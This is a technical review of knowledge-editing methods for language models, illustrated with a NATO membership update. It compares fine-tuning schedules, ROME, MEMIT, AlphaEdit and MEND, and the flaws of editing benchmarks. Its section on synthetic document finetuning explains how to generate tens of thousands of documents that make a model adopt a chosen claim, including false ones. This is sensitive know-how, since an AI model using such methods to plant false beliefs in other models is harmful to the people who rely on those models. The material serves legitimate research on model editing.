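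Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, propose instead that a model first memorise facts by rote and then learn what they mean. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as that between a person and their mother. In the first phase, the model trains repeatedly on only the two names in each fact, with a meaningless "key token" between them. In the second, it trains briefly on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" The model learns from these questions what the key token means, and can then apply that meaning to the pairs it has only memorised.

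Qwen2.5-1.5B made 20 passes through the pairs, then trained once on 50 facts per relation, all with the same question wording. Afterwards, it correctly answered 76% of questions in ten new wordings. It also answered questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although all the training was in English. Its answers to unrelated questions about the same people did not shift towards the memorised names.

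More memorisation led to better results. For facts about authors, three passes in the first phase gave 35% accuracy on new wordings, six gave 89% and 20 gave 98%. After 20 passes, even one fact with one question, repeated eight times, gave 76% accuracy.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that repetition ties an answer to the trained wording. After the first phase, the model gave the memorised answers almost no probability without the key token. The second phase connected that token to ordinary language. When Wu and colleagues used a meaningful question instead of the key token in the first phase, the model could still learn a second wording, but its answers to the first one got worse.

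The two-phase method needs less training text when an editor has many facts of the same kind. With ten question wordings, it reached about 90% accuracy with roughly 100,000 training tokens, while ordinary fine-tuning on the questions needed about 200,000. With one wording, both methods used about 100,000 tokens, but the two-phase method was much more accurate. It only partly helped with reversed questions, raising accuracy on the mother relation from 0 to 26%.

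The method has two drawbacks for the NATO edit. A single correction has no other pairs that share its relation, though an editor could have the model memorise the newest members of many organisations at once. Wu and colleagues also did not test whether their method can replace a fact the model already knows. The model already completes "newest member of NATO" with "Finland", so the second phase might connect the key token to a phrase that still produces the old answer.

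### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) surrounds the new fact with the kinds of text in which a model would normally have met it. Slocum and colleagues produced the documents as follows:

1. Write the universe context for the claim.
2. Ask a language model for types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
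3. Ask for specific ideas within each type. A textbook on European politics might contain an exercise on the enlargement of NATO.
4. Have the model write each document in full, at about 500 tokens.
5. Have it criticise and revise each document once.

They generated 40,000 documents for each claim, or about 20 million tokens. This cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and would have cost about $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. They then mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a LoRA on the combined set, usually in a single pass.

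#### Why the mixture needs web pages and a marker

Training only on documents about one subject makes a model more likely to bring up that subject in any context. One of the models had learned from synthetic documents that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had passed its trials with great success. When asked how American regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases in general, it brought up the ALS drug. Including the web pages in training reduces this tendency.

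Slocum and colleagues also put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document and excluded it from the loss. The model therefore doesn't learn to write the marker, but it can learn to associate the marker with the subject. The marker is absent in ordinary use, so the model should be less likely to mention the claim, although it can still use the information when a question requires it. Combining the marker with web pages worked better than using web pages alone. The model learned the claim less well when the researchers included the marker in the loss, and unwanted mentions increased when they removed the web pages. With both measures, the models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training.

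#### Which features of the documents matter

Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents in several ways to see what made them effective. Making the documents agree with the universe context and state the claim clearly helped most. Making them more realistic mattered much less. Replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made no difference. One round of revision helped, but a second did not. Documents also worked better than the same amount of plain explanatory text.

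Adding documents helped up to a point. The researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the models learned most claims with between 2,000 and 10,000, or about one to five million tokens. For plausible claims, several passes through a smaller set worked as well as one pass through a large one. For one egregious claim, cutting the set to 2,000 documents without changing the number of training steps lowered the share of answers that fitted the claim from 80% to 50%.

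Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the total at 40,000 texts and changing the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, all the texts were paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tests of indirect consequences and rough estimates. Separate tests are needed to tell whether a model believes the claim.

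### When questions work better and when documents do

Zhao and colleagues found that articles were one of the worst training formats, but Slocum and colleagues produced deep changes by training on documents. The two studies differ in nearly every way that could affect the result.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | About 2,500 tokens per fact | About 20 million tokens per claim |
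| Learned by one model | 20 to 4,000 separate facts | One claim with supporting details |
| Documents | Encyclopedia-style, many facts in each | Many types, all supporting one claim |
| Earlier belief to overcome | Little or none | Often a strong one |
| Main tests | Specific answers, gaps in articles, reasoning problems | Whether replies fit the false or the true account |

Slocum used about 8,000 times as much text for each claim as Zhao and colleagues used for each fact, though each claim included several related facts. Even 2,000 documents, the low end of the range that worked, contain about 400 times as much text as Zhao and colleagues used for a fact. Documents therefore look like an inefficient way to teach a single answer, although some of that text was needed to overcome what the model had learned before.

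With enough text, the format seems to matter less. Slocum and colleagues also generated conversations that supported their claims. These worked as well as documents when the loss covered both the user's messages and the replies, but less well when it covered only the replies. Gangadhar and Stratos, by contrast, got better results on CounterFact by leaving the prompt out of the loss. Their prompts were short and contained nothing new to learn, whereas the user's messages in a generated conversation can contain details related to the claim.

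Differences between the tests explain much of the remaining disagreement. Most of Zhao's tests asked for the fact itself, and training on questions with answers was no longer ahead on the reasoning problems. In Slocum's comparison, variety helped little with direct questions but a great deal with indirect ones. Both studies are consistent with the view that short, focused texts can teach a model the answer, but that it needs training text that applies the fact to use it more widely. Neither study compared short questions with varied documents at the same number of tokens, so the best way to divide a fixed token budget between them is unknown.

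### A training set for the NATO edit

Correcting a single fact takes little enough effort that the editor can combine these methods. The set below is a reasonable starting point, though nobody has tested this exact mixture.

| Part | Texts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements, half of them starting with Sweden | 200 | Sweden entered NATO in March 2024 and is its latest member. |
| Questions with answers | 300 | Who was the last to enter the Atlantic alliance? Sweden, in March 2024. |
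| Consequences | 300 | Sweden's accession raised the number of allies from 31 to 32. |
| Worked reasoning | 200 | NATO's newest member is Sweden, and Swedes pay in kronor, so the newest member's currency is the krona. |
| Facts that stay the same | 500 | Finland was the 31st country to join NATO. South Sudan is the newest member of the United Nations. |
| Varied documents | 2,000 | A news report on the raising of the Swedish flag at NATO headquarters; a ministry briefing on Baltic air patrols |
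| Ordinary web pages | 3,500 | A recipe, a film review, a repair guide |

The restatements and questions are mainly meant to help the model answer paraphrased and reversed questions. The worked reasoning and documents are meant to help with questions that depend on the fact without asking for it. Most texts should give the date of accession, so that the model can still name Finland as the newest member at the end of 2023. The synthetic documents can include the masked marker, but the training questions should omit it because users' questions won't include it.

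The editor should keep the exact test questions out of every part of the training set. If "What is the capital of NATO's newest member?" appears in training, a correct answer to it no longer shows that the model can combine the two facts. The worked example therefore uses the currency and leaves the capital for the test. The protected facts need the same separation between training and test, or the test will measure only whether the model remembers the sentences meant to protect them.

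The 2,000 documents would cost about $4 at the price Slocum and colleagues paid. They contain about a million tokens, which is near the smallest amount that got models to adopt a claim in those experiments. That is a sensible amount to start with for a plausible claim about a recent event. If the model then answers direct questions correctly but not indirect ones, the editor can increase the number of documents to 10,000, for a total of about $20, preferably by adding new types of document rather than more paraphrases.

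## Choosing which weights to train and in what order

After preparing the training text, the editor chooses which weights to train, how many texts to use in each step, how many passes to make and how to order the edits. Order matters mainly when there are many corrections, as there usually are when updating a 2023 model. For years, researchers trained corrections in an order that made fine-tuning look much worse than it is.

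### One edit at a time, or all of them together

Suppose the editor also wants the model to know that Bulgaria became the newest member of the euro area in January 2026. The editor could train on the NATO sentence until the model has learned it, then do the same with the euro sentence. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training, and they found it in the published code of earlier studies that edited models by fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, which means it goes through the whole shuffled list of edits several times.

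Depth-first training tends to overwrite earlier edits. Training steps on the euro sentence also change the answers to similar prompts, including "The newest member of NATO is". Training never returns to the NATO sentence, so nothing corrects the change. Breadth-first training returns to the sentence on the next pass. If "Sweden" has become less probable by then, the error on that sentence is larger, and so is the gradient that restores the answer.

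Yang and colleagues observed this with 1,000 edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, which they split into five groups of 200. They used FT-M, which trains the feed-forward weights of one layer and computes the loss only on the answer. After depth-first training, LLaMA-3-8B gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. After five breadth-first passes, it gave the new answer for 97% to 99% of each group.

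They then compared the two orders on three models and two test sets, still training on one edit per step. Each model had to write out its answers. They measured general ability as the average score on five standard tests, including school mathematics and translation.

| Model and test set | New answer, trained wording | New answer, other wordings | General ability | General ability before editing |
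|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, ZsRE | 75.3% → 99.7% | 67.2% → 91.8% | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, CounterFact | 80.0% → 99.9% | 52.6% → 75.1% | 29.9 → 30.9 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B, ZsRE | 41.1% → 100% | 24.6% → 83.5% | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Mistral-7B, CounterFact | 59.7% → 99.9% | 25.6% → 59.1% | 16.9 → 20.5 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 58.7% → 99.8% | 34.6% → 77.6% | 25.4 → 34.3 | 58.5 |
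| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 67.7% → 99.9% | 25.6% → 35.4% | 32.6 → 33.2 | 58.5 |

The first number in each pair is for depth-first training and the second is for breadth-first. Switching to breadth-first training helped AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, even more, raising its reliability with LLaMA-3-8B on ZsRE from 3.8% to 90.5%. Two other methods had near-zero reliability in either order, one because it trained only on the last token of each answer and the other because it changed too few weights.

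Breadth-first training made reliability almost perfect, but it did not close the gap between the trained wording and other wordings. The gap is widest for Qwen2.5-7B on CounterFact, with 99.9% success on the trained wording and 35.4% on others. Part of this gap comes from how CounterFact tests other wordings. Yang and colleagues point out that its "paraphrases" put irrelevant text in front of the trained prompt, such as a stranger's name before a question about the baseball player Dave Winfield. In a later run with 3,000 edits, Qwen gave the new answer to only 11.8% of these prompts. Adding five random openings to each training prompt raised this to 44.9%.

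The training software mattered almost as much. When the researchers repeated that run in LlamaFactory, a popular training program, Qwen's score rose from 11.8% to 41.8% and LLaMA's from 33.2% to 71.5%, without random openings. They suspect that low-level differences caused the gains, such as averaging the loss over tokens instead of over examples. A low paraphrase score can therefore be due to the training program as well as the method.

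The table also shows heavy damage to general ability in both orders. Larger batches reduced this damage, because averaging the gradients of many edits gives a steadier direction than a step based on the peculiarities of a single edit. With larger batches, models edited with FT-M kept more of their general ability than those edited with AdaLoRA. Larger batches also lowered generalisation somewhat, especially for AdaLoRA.

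Corrections often arrive over months. Yang and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid depth-first training in this case. The editor can add each new edit to the stored list and train on the whole list again, or collect edits and train on them in groups. Both are practical because an edit took less than a second of training in the paper's main tests.

### Which layers and modules to train

To find out where to train, Yang and colleagues separately trained five sets of weights in every layer of the same three models: the whole layer, the attention part, the feed-forward part, and each of two matrices inside the feed-forward part. The first matrix expands the hidden state, and the second, the down-projection, returns it to its original size. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers, so testing it took 160 runs of 1,000 ZsRE edits each.

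The models could learn the trained wording at almost every location, but results on paraphrases varied much more. They were best when training the early layers (roughly 3 to 8), fell in the middle, recovered a little around layers 20 to 25 and then fell again. Training a whole layer or a whole feed-forward part made the edit work on more paraphrases than training a single matrix, but it did more harm to general ability. The models kept their general ability best when training was limited to one feed-forward matrix, particularly in a later layer.

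Yang and colleagues prioritised general ability, reasoning that more varied training text can improve generalisation afterwards. They chose the down-projection in layer 22 for LLaMA and in layer 6 for Qwen, and all of layer 23 for Mistral. Their method, LocFT-BF, combines breadth-first passes, batches and a chosen location. For larger Qwen models, they skipped the search and successfully used either the same layer number or the same relative depth.

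Their tests covered paraphrases but not multi-hop questions, for which a late layer may be a poor choice. Feng and colleagues found that a model needs a new fact in its earlier layers if it has to use that fact to look up another. An edit in layer 22 leaves the model few layers to get from "Sweden" to "Stockholm", unless the editor also aligns the layers during training, as Dai and colleagues did. An editor who cares about multi-hop questions should train earlier layers too.

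#### What this means for the idea that facts have a location

The scan is evidence against the idea that a fact sits in particular layers and is best edited there, as is earlier work by Hase and colleagues. In GPT-J, they found that ROME achieved on average at least 96% of the possible gain in probability at every layer they tried except the last. They also found that causal tracing is almost no help in choosing where to edit. At layer 6, which ROME usually targets, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13).

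To check whether their result was specific to overwriting facts, they also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and restoring an answer after adding noise to the subject. They repeated the tests with MEMIT and fine-tuning. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success in any of these tests.

Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A strong enough addition to the hidden state in one layer can override what the other layers contributed. They studied only two older models and short English prompts, but Yang's scan extends the result to newer models and to attention weights.

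The evidence still supports a weaker version of the localisation claim, that the location of an edit affects which questions it carries over to. The early layers where Yang's edits generalised best overlap with the layers MEMIT edits, which were chosen by tracing. Tracing also identified the last token of the subject as important, and ROME works better when applied there than at other tokens.

#### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

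Training every weight carries an edit further. The table compares it with Yang's chosen locations, using LlamaFactory and 3,000 ZsRE edits.

| Model | Weights trained | New answer, trained wording | New answer, paraphrases | General ability (before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | One matrix | 95.1% | 79.1% | 56.0 (57.3) |
| LLaMA-3-8B | All | 98.5% | 87.6% | 40.4 (57.3) |
| Mistral-7B | One layer | 95.0% | 71.4% | 41.4 (44.8) |
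| Mistral-7B | All | 96.4% | 87.4% | 16.1 (44.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One matrix | 98.8% | 75.7% | 60.8 (58.5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All | 99.2% | 84.7% | 59.1 (58.5) |

Yang and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning is too destructive for practical use. That holds for LLaMA and Mistral, but Qwen lost nothing on these edits and only about five points on CounterFact. Someone editing a Qwen model might reasonably accept that loss in exchange for nine more points on paraphrases.

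LoRA also limits the damage, but by restricting the form of the weight change rather than which weights change. In the breadth-first runs with one edit per step, AdaLoRA left LLaMA with a general ability score of 49.9 after the ZsRE edits, compared with 39.3 for FT-M. But it learned less than FT-M, reaching 90.5% on the trained wording and 69.7% on paraphrases.

### When to stop, and what to hold still

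Yang and colleagues measured side effects by general ability, which is a coarser measure than locality. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) tested the same method on locality in *KLOD*. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, LLaMA-3-8B gave the new answer to 99.8% of the trained prompts but kept its earlier answers to only 1.9% of the prompts whose answers should not have changed. CounterFact is a hard test of locality because those prompts ask the same kind of question about similar subjects. On ZsRE, where the prompts are unrelated to the edits, the model kept 51% of its earlier answers.

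Ordinary training keeps pushing "Sweden" towards 100%, and it doesn't matter to the loss what happens to all the other tokens. KLOD, the method that Jeong and colleagues propose, changes the loss in three ways:

- It stops pushing once the new answer reaches a set probability, normally 85%.
- It penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the other tokens.
- It penalises any change in what the model predicts at earlier positions in the prompt.

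If the model starts with 80% of its probability on Finland, 5% on Sweden and 15% on everything else, the ideal result is 85% on Sweden, 12.6% on Finland and 2.4% on the rest. Finland and the rest keep their old ratio of 80 to 15.

With this loss, locality on CounterFact rose from 1.9% to 44.8%, while generalisation fell from 55.8% to 47.4%. Stopping early did little by itself, since locality was only 2.0% without the two penalties. The penalty on the other tokens contributed most, and removing it lowered locality to 9.2%.

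The stopping point still matters when the penalties are used. When Jeong and colleagues raised the target from 85% to almost 100%, generalisation rose to 62.4% and locality fell to 19.5%. The toy model with two answers predicts the same pattern. Gangadhar and Stratos protected neighbouring facts by adding such facts to the training text. Nobody has compared the two remedies directly.

### Editors that calculate or predict the change

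ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND replace some or all of the gradient steps with another calculation. They are easiest to compare with fine-tuning by looking at a single matrix W. For one token, W receives an input *k* (the key) and produces an output. A gradient step changes W by

−η × *d* × *k*ᵀ

where η is the learning rate and *d* records how the loss would respond to each number in the output. This product of a column and a row is a rank-one matrix. For another prompt with key *k′*, the output changes in proportion to *k* · *k′*, the sum of the products of their entries. So the edit spills over onto prompts with similar keys.

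**ROME** also makes a rank-one change, but with a different row. Meng and colleagues first find the output *v* that produces the new answer, then set

Δ = (*v* − W*k*) × (C⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀC⁻¹*k*)

C records which directions are common in the keys of ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse makes the edit depend less on those directions and more on what distinguishes this key. Suppose the key for NATO is (3, 1) and the key for the European Union is (3, −1), and that in ordinary text the square of the first entry averages 9 and the square of the second averages 1. A gradient step large enough to fix NATO's output would also apply 80% of the change to the European Union's output, since (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. ROME would apply none of it, since (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0. Real keys have thousands of entries and do not separate this completely.

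The formula protects other facts about NATO less, because ROME's key represents NATO rather than the question about its newest member. This may help explain why, in tests by Ye and colleagues, models edited with the closely related MEMIT often preferred the new answer when asked other questions about the same subject.

As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts it, ROME requires the new output to be exact, whereas **MEMIT** minimises the squared error on new and old keys together. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, give the solution as

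Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the new keys side by side, R holds the required change in output for each key, and C₀ is a weighted version of ROME's C. A larger weight preserves old facts better but stores new ones less accurately. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J), working from the lowest to the highest and recalculating the keys after each layer.

**AlphaEdit** (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove that compromise. It collects keys K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, builds a matrix P that satisfies PK₀ = 0, and adds ΔP to the weights instead of Δ. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the outputs for those keys do not change. In practice, the keys use almost every direction at least slightly, so the method treats weakly used directions as unused, and the equality holds only approximately.

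That approximation seems to remove most of P's effect. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that with the usual settings only a few dozen directions count as used, so P is almost equal to the identity matrix and multiplying by it changes almost nothing. Switching P off hardly affected the results, while changing the strength of AlphaEdit's penalty on large updates affected them a great deal. AlphaEdit works well in many tests, but apparently because of this penalty rather than P, which its developers credited.

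**MEND**, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a small second network to alter the gradient. This network takes the two vectors *d* and *k* from an ordinary gradient on the new fact and returns two altered vectors, whose product becomes the change to W. Its developers train it beforehand on many example edits, rewarding changes that carry over to paraphrases and leave unrelated answers unchanged. MEND can therefore learn which parts of a gradient generalise, but it needs this extra training and may do badly on edits unlike its examples.

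These methods have the same problem with order as fine-tuning. After Meng and colleagues made 10,000 ZsRE edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the trained prompts with MEMIT and 69.6% with plain fine-tuning. The rate was 21.0% with ROME, applied to one fact after another, and 19.4% with MEND, both below the unedited model's 26.4%. The researchers suspected that fine-tuning did better than ROME and MEND because it applied its objective only once, an explanation that Yang and colleagues' later results supported. MEMIT also does worse when facts are edited one at a time, though *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that the model then forgot only about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME.

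Liu and colleagues measured the effect of order on newer models. On LLaMA-3-8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both broke down after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, while joint editing still worked after 10,000. They also proved upper limits on the size of the weights. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits if each edit is calculated without regard to earlier ones, and with the logarithm of that number if the calculation includes a penalty for disturbing earlier edits. With joint editing, the limit does not rise. They also derived an update that takes edits one at a time but gives the same weights as a joint calculation. It keeps a running total of all past keys and measures every change against the original model.

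### Recent comparisons, and who ran them

The table shows three recent comparisons on LLaMA-3-8B and CounterFact. The last column shows how well the model preserved answers that should not change.

| Tested by | Edits | Method | New answer, trained wording | New answer, other wordings | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 3,000 | **LocFT-BF** | 99.7% | 33.2% | Not tested |
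| | | **LocFT-BF, random openings added** | 99.6% | 50.9% | Not tested |
| | | MEMIT | 71.9% | 48.5% | Not tested |
| | | AlphaEdit | 94.3% | 39.9% | Not tested |
| Jeong and colleagues | 3,000 | **KLOD** | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% |
| | | LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% |
| | | AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% |
| | | ROME | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Yang, Fu and colleagues | 1,000 | **FisherEdit** | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% |
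| | | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 90.2% | 73.3% |
| | | Older constrained fine-tuning | 65.0% | 58.1% | 41.6% |
| | | MEND | 48.4% | 48.4% | 51.1% |
| | | MEMIT | 48.0% | 47.6% | 52.5% |

Bold marks the method each group developed, which always comes out best in that group's own overall assessment. FisherEdit keeps the ROME family's calculated update but penalises changes to each weight according to how strongly the model's predictions depend on that weight.

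The three groups report different results for the same methods. On Qwen2.5-7B, Yang, Fu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's reliability was 100% after 1,000 edits. After 3,000 edits, Yang and colleagues found 32% and Jeong and colleagues found 0%. The number of edits probably explains some of this, given the breakdown that Liu and colleagues observed. The scoring also differed, as Yang and colleagues let the model write its whole answer, while Jeong and colleagues supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step. Even for LocFT-BF on LLaMA, where the method and the general tests were nominally the same, Yang and colleagues found almost no loss of general ability after the CounterFact edits (57.3 to 57.1), while Jeong and colleagues found a large loss (62.1 to 41.9).

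The comparisons at 3,000 edits also favour fine-tuning because LocFT-BF goes through all the edits together several times, whereas MEMIT and AlphaEdit receive them in successive batches. Some of its lead may therefore come from this ordering rather than from gradient descent. But joint editing does not prevent side effects. When Qwen3-8B was edited with the joint-equivalent version of MEMIT that Liu and colleagues developed, locality was 11% after the first 1,000 CounterFact edits. After 10,000, the model still gave 91% of the new answers, but locality was 9%.

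Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage in speed and scale. LocFT-BF took 0.4 seconds per edit on LLaMA and CounterFact, compared with about 10 seconds for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Yang and colleagues made 100,000 ZsRE edits to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The edited model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the trained prompts and 57.6% of the paraphrases, and its general ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. Smaller models may be less robust. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every method tested on Llama-3.1-8B declined after enough successive edits, though the number of edits varied by method.

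None of these comparisons used training text as varied as the set proposed for the NATO edit. For that one correction, the editor can shuffle all the texts, train in batches and use LoRA across many layers, so that the new fact is not confined to a late layer. If the model then calls Sweden the newest member of the European Union, the editor can stop training earlier or add to the training text more facts that should stay the same.

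## Testing other wordings, consequences and multi-step questions

An editor has to ask the model questions to find out whether it now calls Sweden the newest member of the European Union. The questions come from the list written before training, which contains paraphrases held out of the training text, aliases, reversed questions, multi-hop questions (which combine the new fact with another one) and questions about neighbouring facts.

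### Tests of consequences

Early editing studies mostly tested paraphrases and neighbouring facts. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) also tested the consequences of an edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 recent facts from Wikidata, 1,000 falsehoods about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 falsehoods about popular ones. The researchers wrote question templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations, such as the rule that siblings share a mother. Software used these to generate about 19 to 27 questions per edit, under six criteria.

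| Criterion | What should happen | NATO example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by a rule change too | Is Sweden a member of NATO? Yes |
| Compositionality I | The model can go on from the new answer to another fact | What is the capital of NATO's newest member? Stockholm |
| Compositionality II | The model can reach the edited fact from another subject | Which country last joined the alliance that the 1949 Washington Treaty created? Sweden |
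| Subject aliasing | The edit holds for other names of the subject | Which country is the newest member of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization? Sweden |
| Preservation | Other entries in a list survive | Name a NATO member other than Sweden. Finland, for example |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject stay the same | In which city does NATO have its headquarters? Brussels |

Cohen and colleagues tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy over the six criteria ranged from 38% to 66%. The edited models answered at least 87% of questions about aliases correctly in every setting. Logical consequences were much harder, especially for popular subjects, about which a model knows many connected facts. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model answered 53.8% of questions about logical consequences correctly for random subjects and 5.5% for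 popular ones. Larger models did better overall. Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than any of the editors and beat ROME by 29 points on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

The researchers also read 200 failures for each combination of model and method they examined. The model still gave the old answer in at most 32% of each set. Otherwise it declined to answer or wrote something else wrong, so the edits had often disturbed related answers without correcting them.

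Two of Cohen and colleagues' scoring rules affect how to read these results. First, they counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model already knew the supporting facts. This separates failed consequences from failed edits, but each method's score then covers a different set of edits. With GPT-J, only about 800 of the 2,000 recent edits remained. The scores also don't show how often an attempted edit produces the right consequence. For example, if 80% of edits succeed and 60% of their consequences follow, someone editing the model will see the right consequence only 48% of the time. Second, they accepted any reply that contained the right name within 20 tokens, so "Helsinki or Stockholm" would pass if either city was correct.

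More recent editing methods still have this problem. Huang and colleagues used RippleEdits to test five locate-then-edit methods on GPT-J. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but also disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. They found that the edits disturbed these facts more when their internal keys were close to the edited fact's key. Locality questions are therefore most informative when they are about closely related facts, such as other facts about NATO, rather than an unrelated subject such as cookery.

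### Teacher forcing and other flattering tests

A score also depends on how the test obtains the model's answer. In ordinary use, a model writes one token at a time, building on what it has already written, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Many editing tests use teacher forcing instead. At each step, the test gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer and checks only whether it predicts the next one.

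Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, use the answer "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to illustrate the problem. Once the test has supplied "Massachusetts", a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question. If the name takes four tokens, a model that would have begun its own answer with "Illinois" can still score 75%.

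Errors also accumulate when a model generates its own text. If it has an 80% chance of correctly predicting each token of a four-token answer, given the correct earlier tokens, its teacher-forced score is 80%, but it writes the whole answer correctly only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time.

"Sweden" is usually a single token, so teacher forcing makes little difference to that answer, though it could inflate the model's score on the date of accession. Popular benchmarks also contain few long answers. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that 20,534 of the 20,877 target answers in CounterFact are single tokens for LLaMA 3. They studied models that fill in masked words over several rounds. In these models, edits with single-token answers worked, but success fell sharply as the answers grew longer.

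Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such choices inflate the results. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and edited each model only on questions it had answered incorrectly. In Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of these errors under a realistic test, compared with about 96% under the usual editing tests.

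To find the causes, they varied the parts of the test, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table gives their results with one more part of the test made realistic. FT-M is the single-layer form of fine-tuning.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
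| A judge model replaces token matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The last step caused the largest drop. The usual test cuts the reply off at the length of the right answer, which hides any text after it. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote the expected "April 1st" but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others kept repeating the right name. A model that writes "Sweden Sweden Sweden" has learned the name but not when to stop, so part of the drop comes from badly formed answers rather than wrong facts.

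Realistic testing also lowered FT-M's success on paraphrases in the new question set, from 98.8% to 57.6%, slightly above its 56.0% on the trained questions. On CounterFact, it still did better on the trained wording (91.6%) than on other wordings (61.3%). Someone who sees an edited model fail on a paraphrase should therefore check whether it can answer the trained question under the same conditions. More recent work, such as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), uses answers that the model writes by itself as a core measure.

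Locality scores can mislead as well. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the reference answer on only about 33% of 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE. Its teacher-forced token score was 40.6% on the questions where it agreed and 37.6% on the others. A score that barely distinguishes known from unknown facts can hardly show whether an edit has damaged the model's knowledge. Liu, Xu and colleagues propose comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit, which requires no reference answer.

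### A new answer given too widely

A model that answered "Sweden" to every question would pass every paraphrase test. Ye and colleagues used EVOKE, a benchmark of false facts, to measure how close edited models come to this behavior. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B preferred the new answer. It should prefer that answer for paraphrases, but not for the questions in the last two columns.

| Editor | Paraphrases | Other questions about the subject | Same question about other subjects |
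|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 98.7% | 88.2% | 92.2% |
| ROME | 99.2% | 57.4% | 15.5% |
| MEMIT | 99.4% | 72.9% | 18.3% |

The three editors' paraphrase scores are within a point of each other, but their side effects differ greatly. If the NATO edit behaved like the fine-tuned model, the edited model would usually rank "Sweden" above the correct answer, "Croatia", as the newest member of the European Union.

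These figures come from comparing the probabilities of only two answers, so 88.2% is not the share of questions the model would answer with the wrong name. The paraphrase score has the same limitation, so this is not a reason to trust it more than the other two columns.

An edit can also leave the old answer in place for some forms of question. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight models and then trained them on sentences with a different answer. The models gave the new answer when they had to produce one, but they could accept both the old and the new answer when asked whether each was correct. After the NATO edit, a model might answer "yes" both to "Is Finland the newest member of NATO?" and to the same question about Sweden.

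Davidson and colleagues point out that the training text never said the old answer was wrong. Adding sentences such as "Finland is no longer NATO's newest member" would supply that information, but the researchers did not test this. They also found that models learn to recognise a correct answer before they can produce it, so a "yes" to the question about Sweden is weak evidence that the edit worked.

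### Where the new fact comes in the chain

Multi-hop scores often combine questions where the new fact supplies the answer, as in Compositionality II, with questions where it is only an intermediate step, as in Compositionality I. These two kinds of question differ greatly in difficulty.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) edited facts in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training a separate LoRA for each edit on the new fact and six paraphrases. The models then answered questions without written reasoning. They were right 81% to 89% of the time when the new fact supplied the answer, but only about 30% when it was an intermediate step (the 95% interval for Qwen2.5-7B was 24% to 36%).

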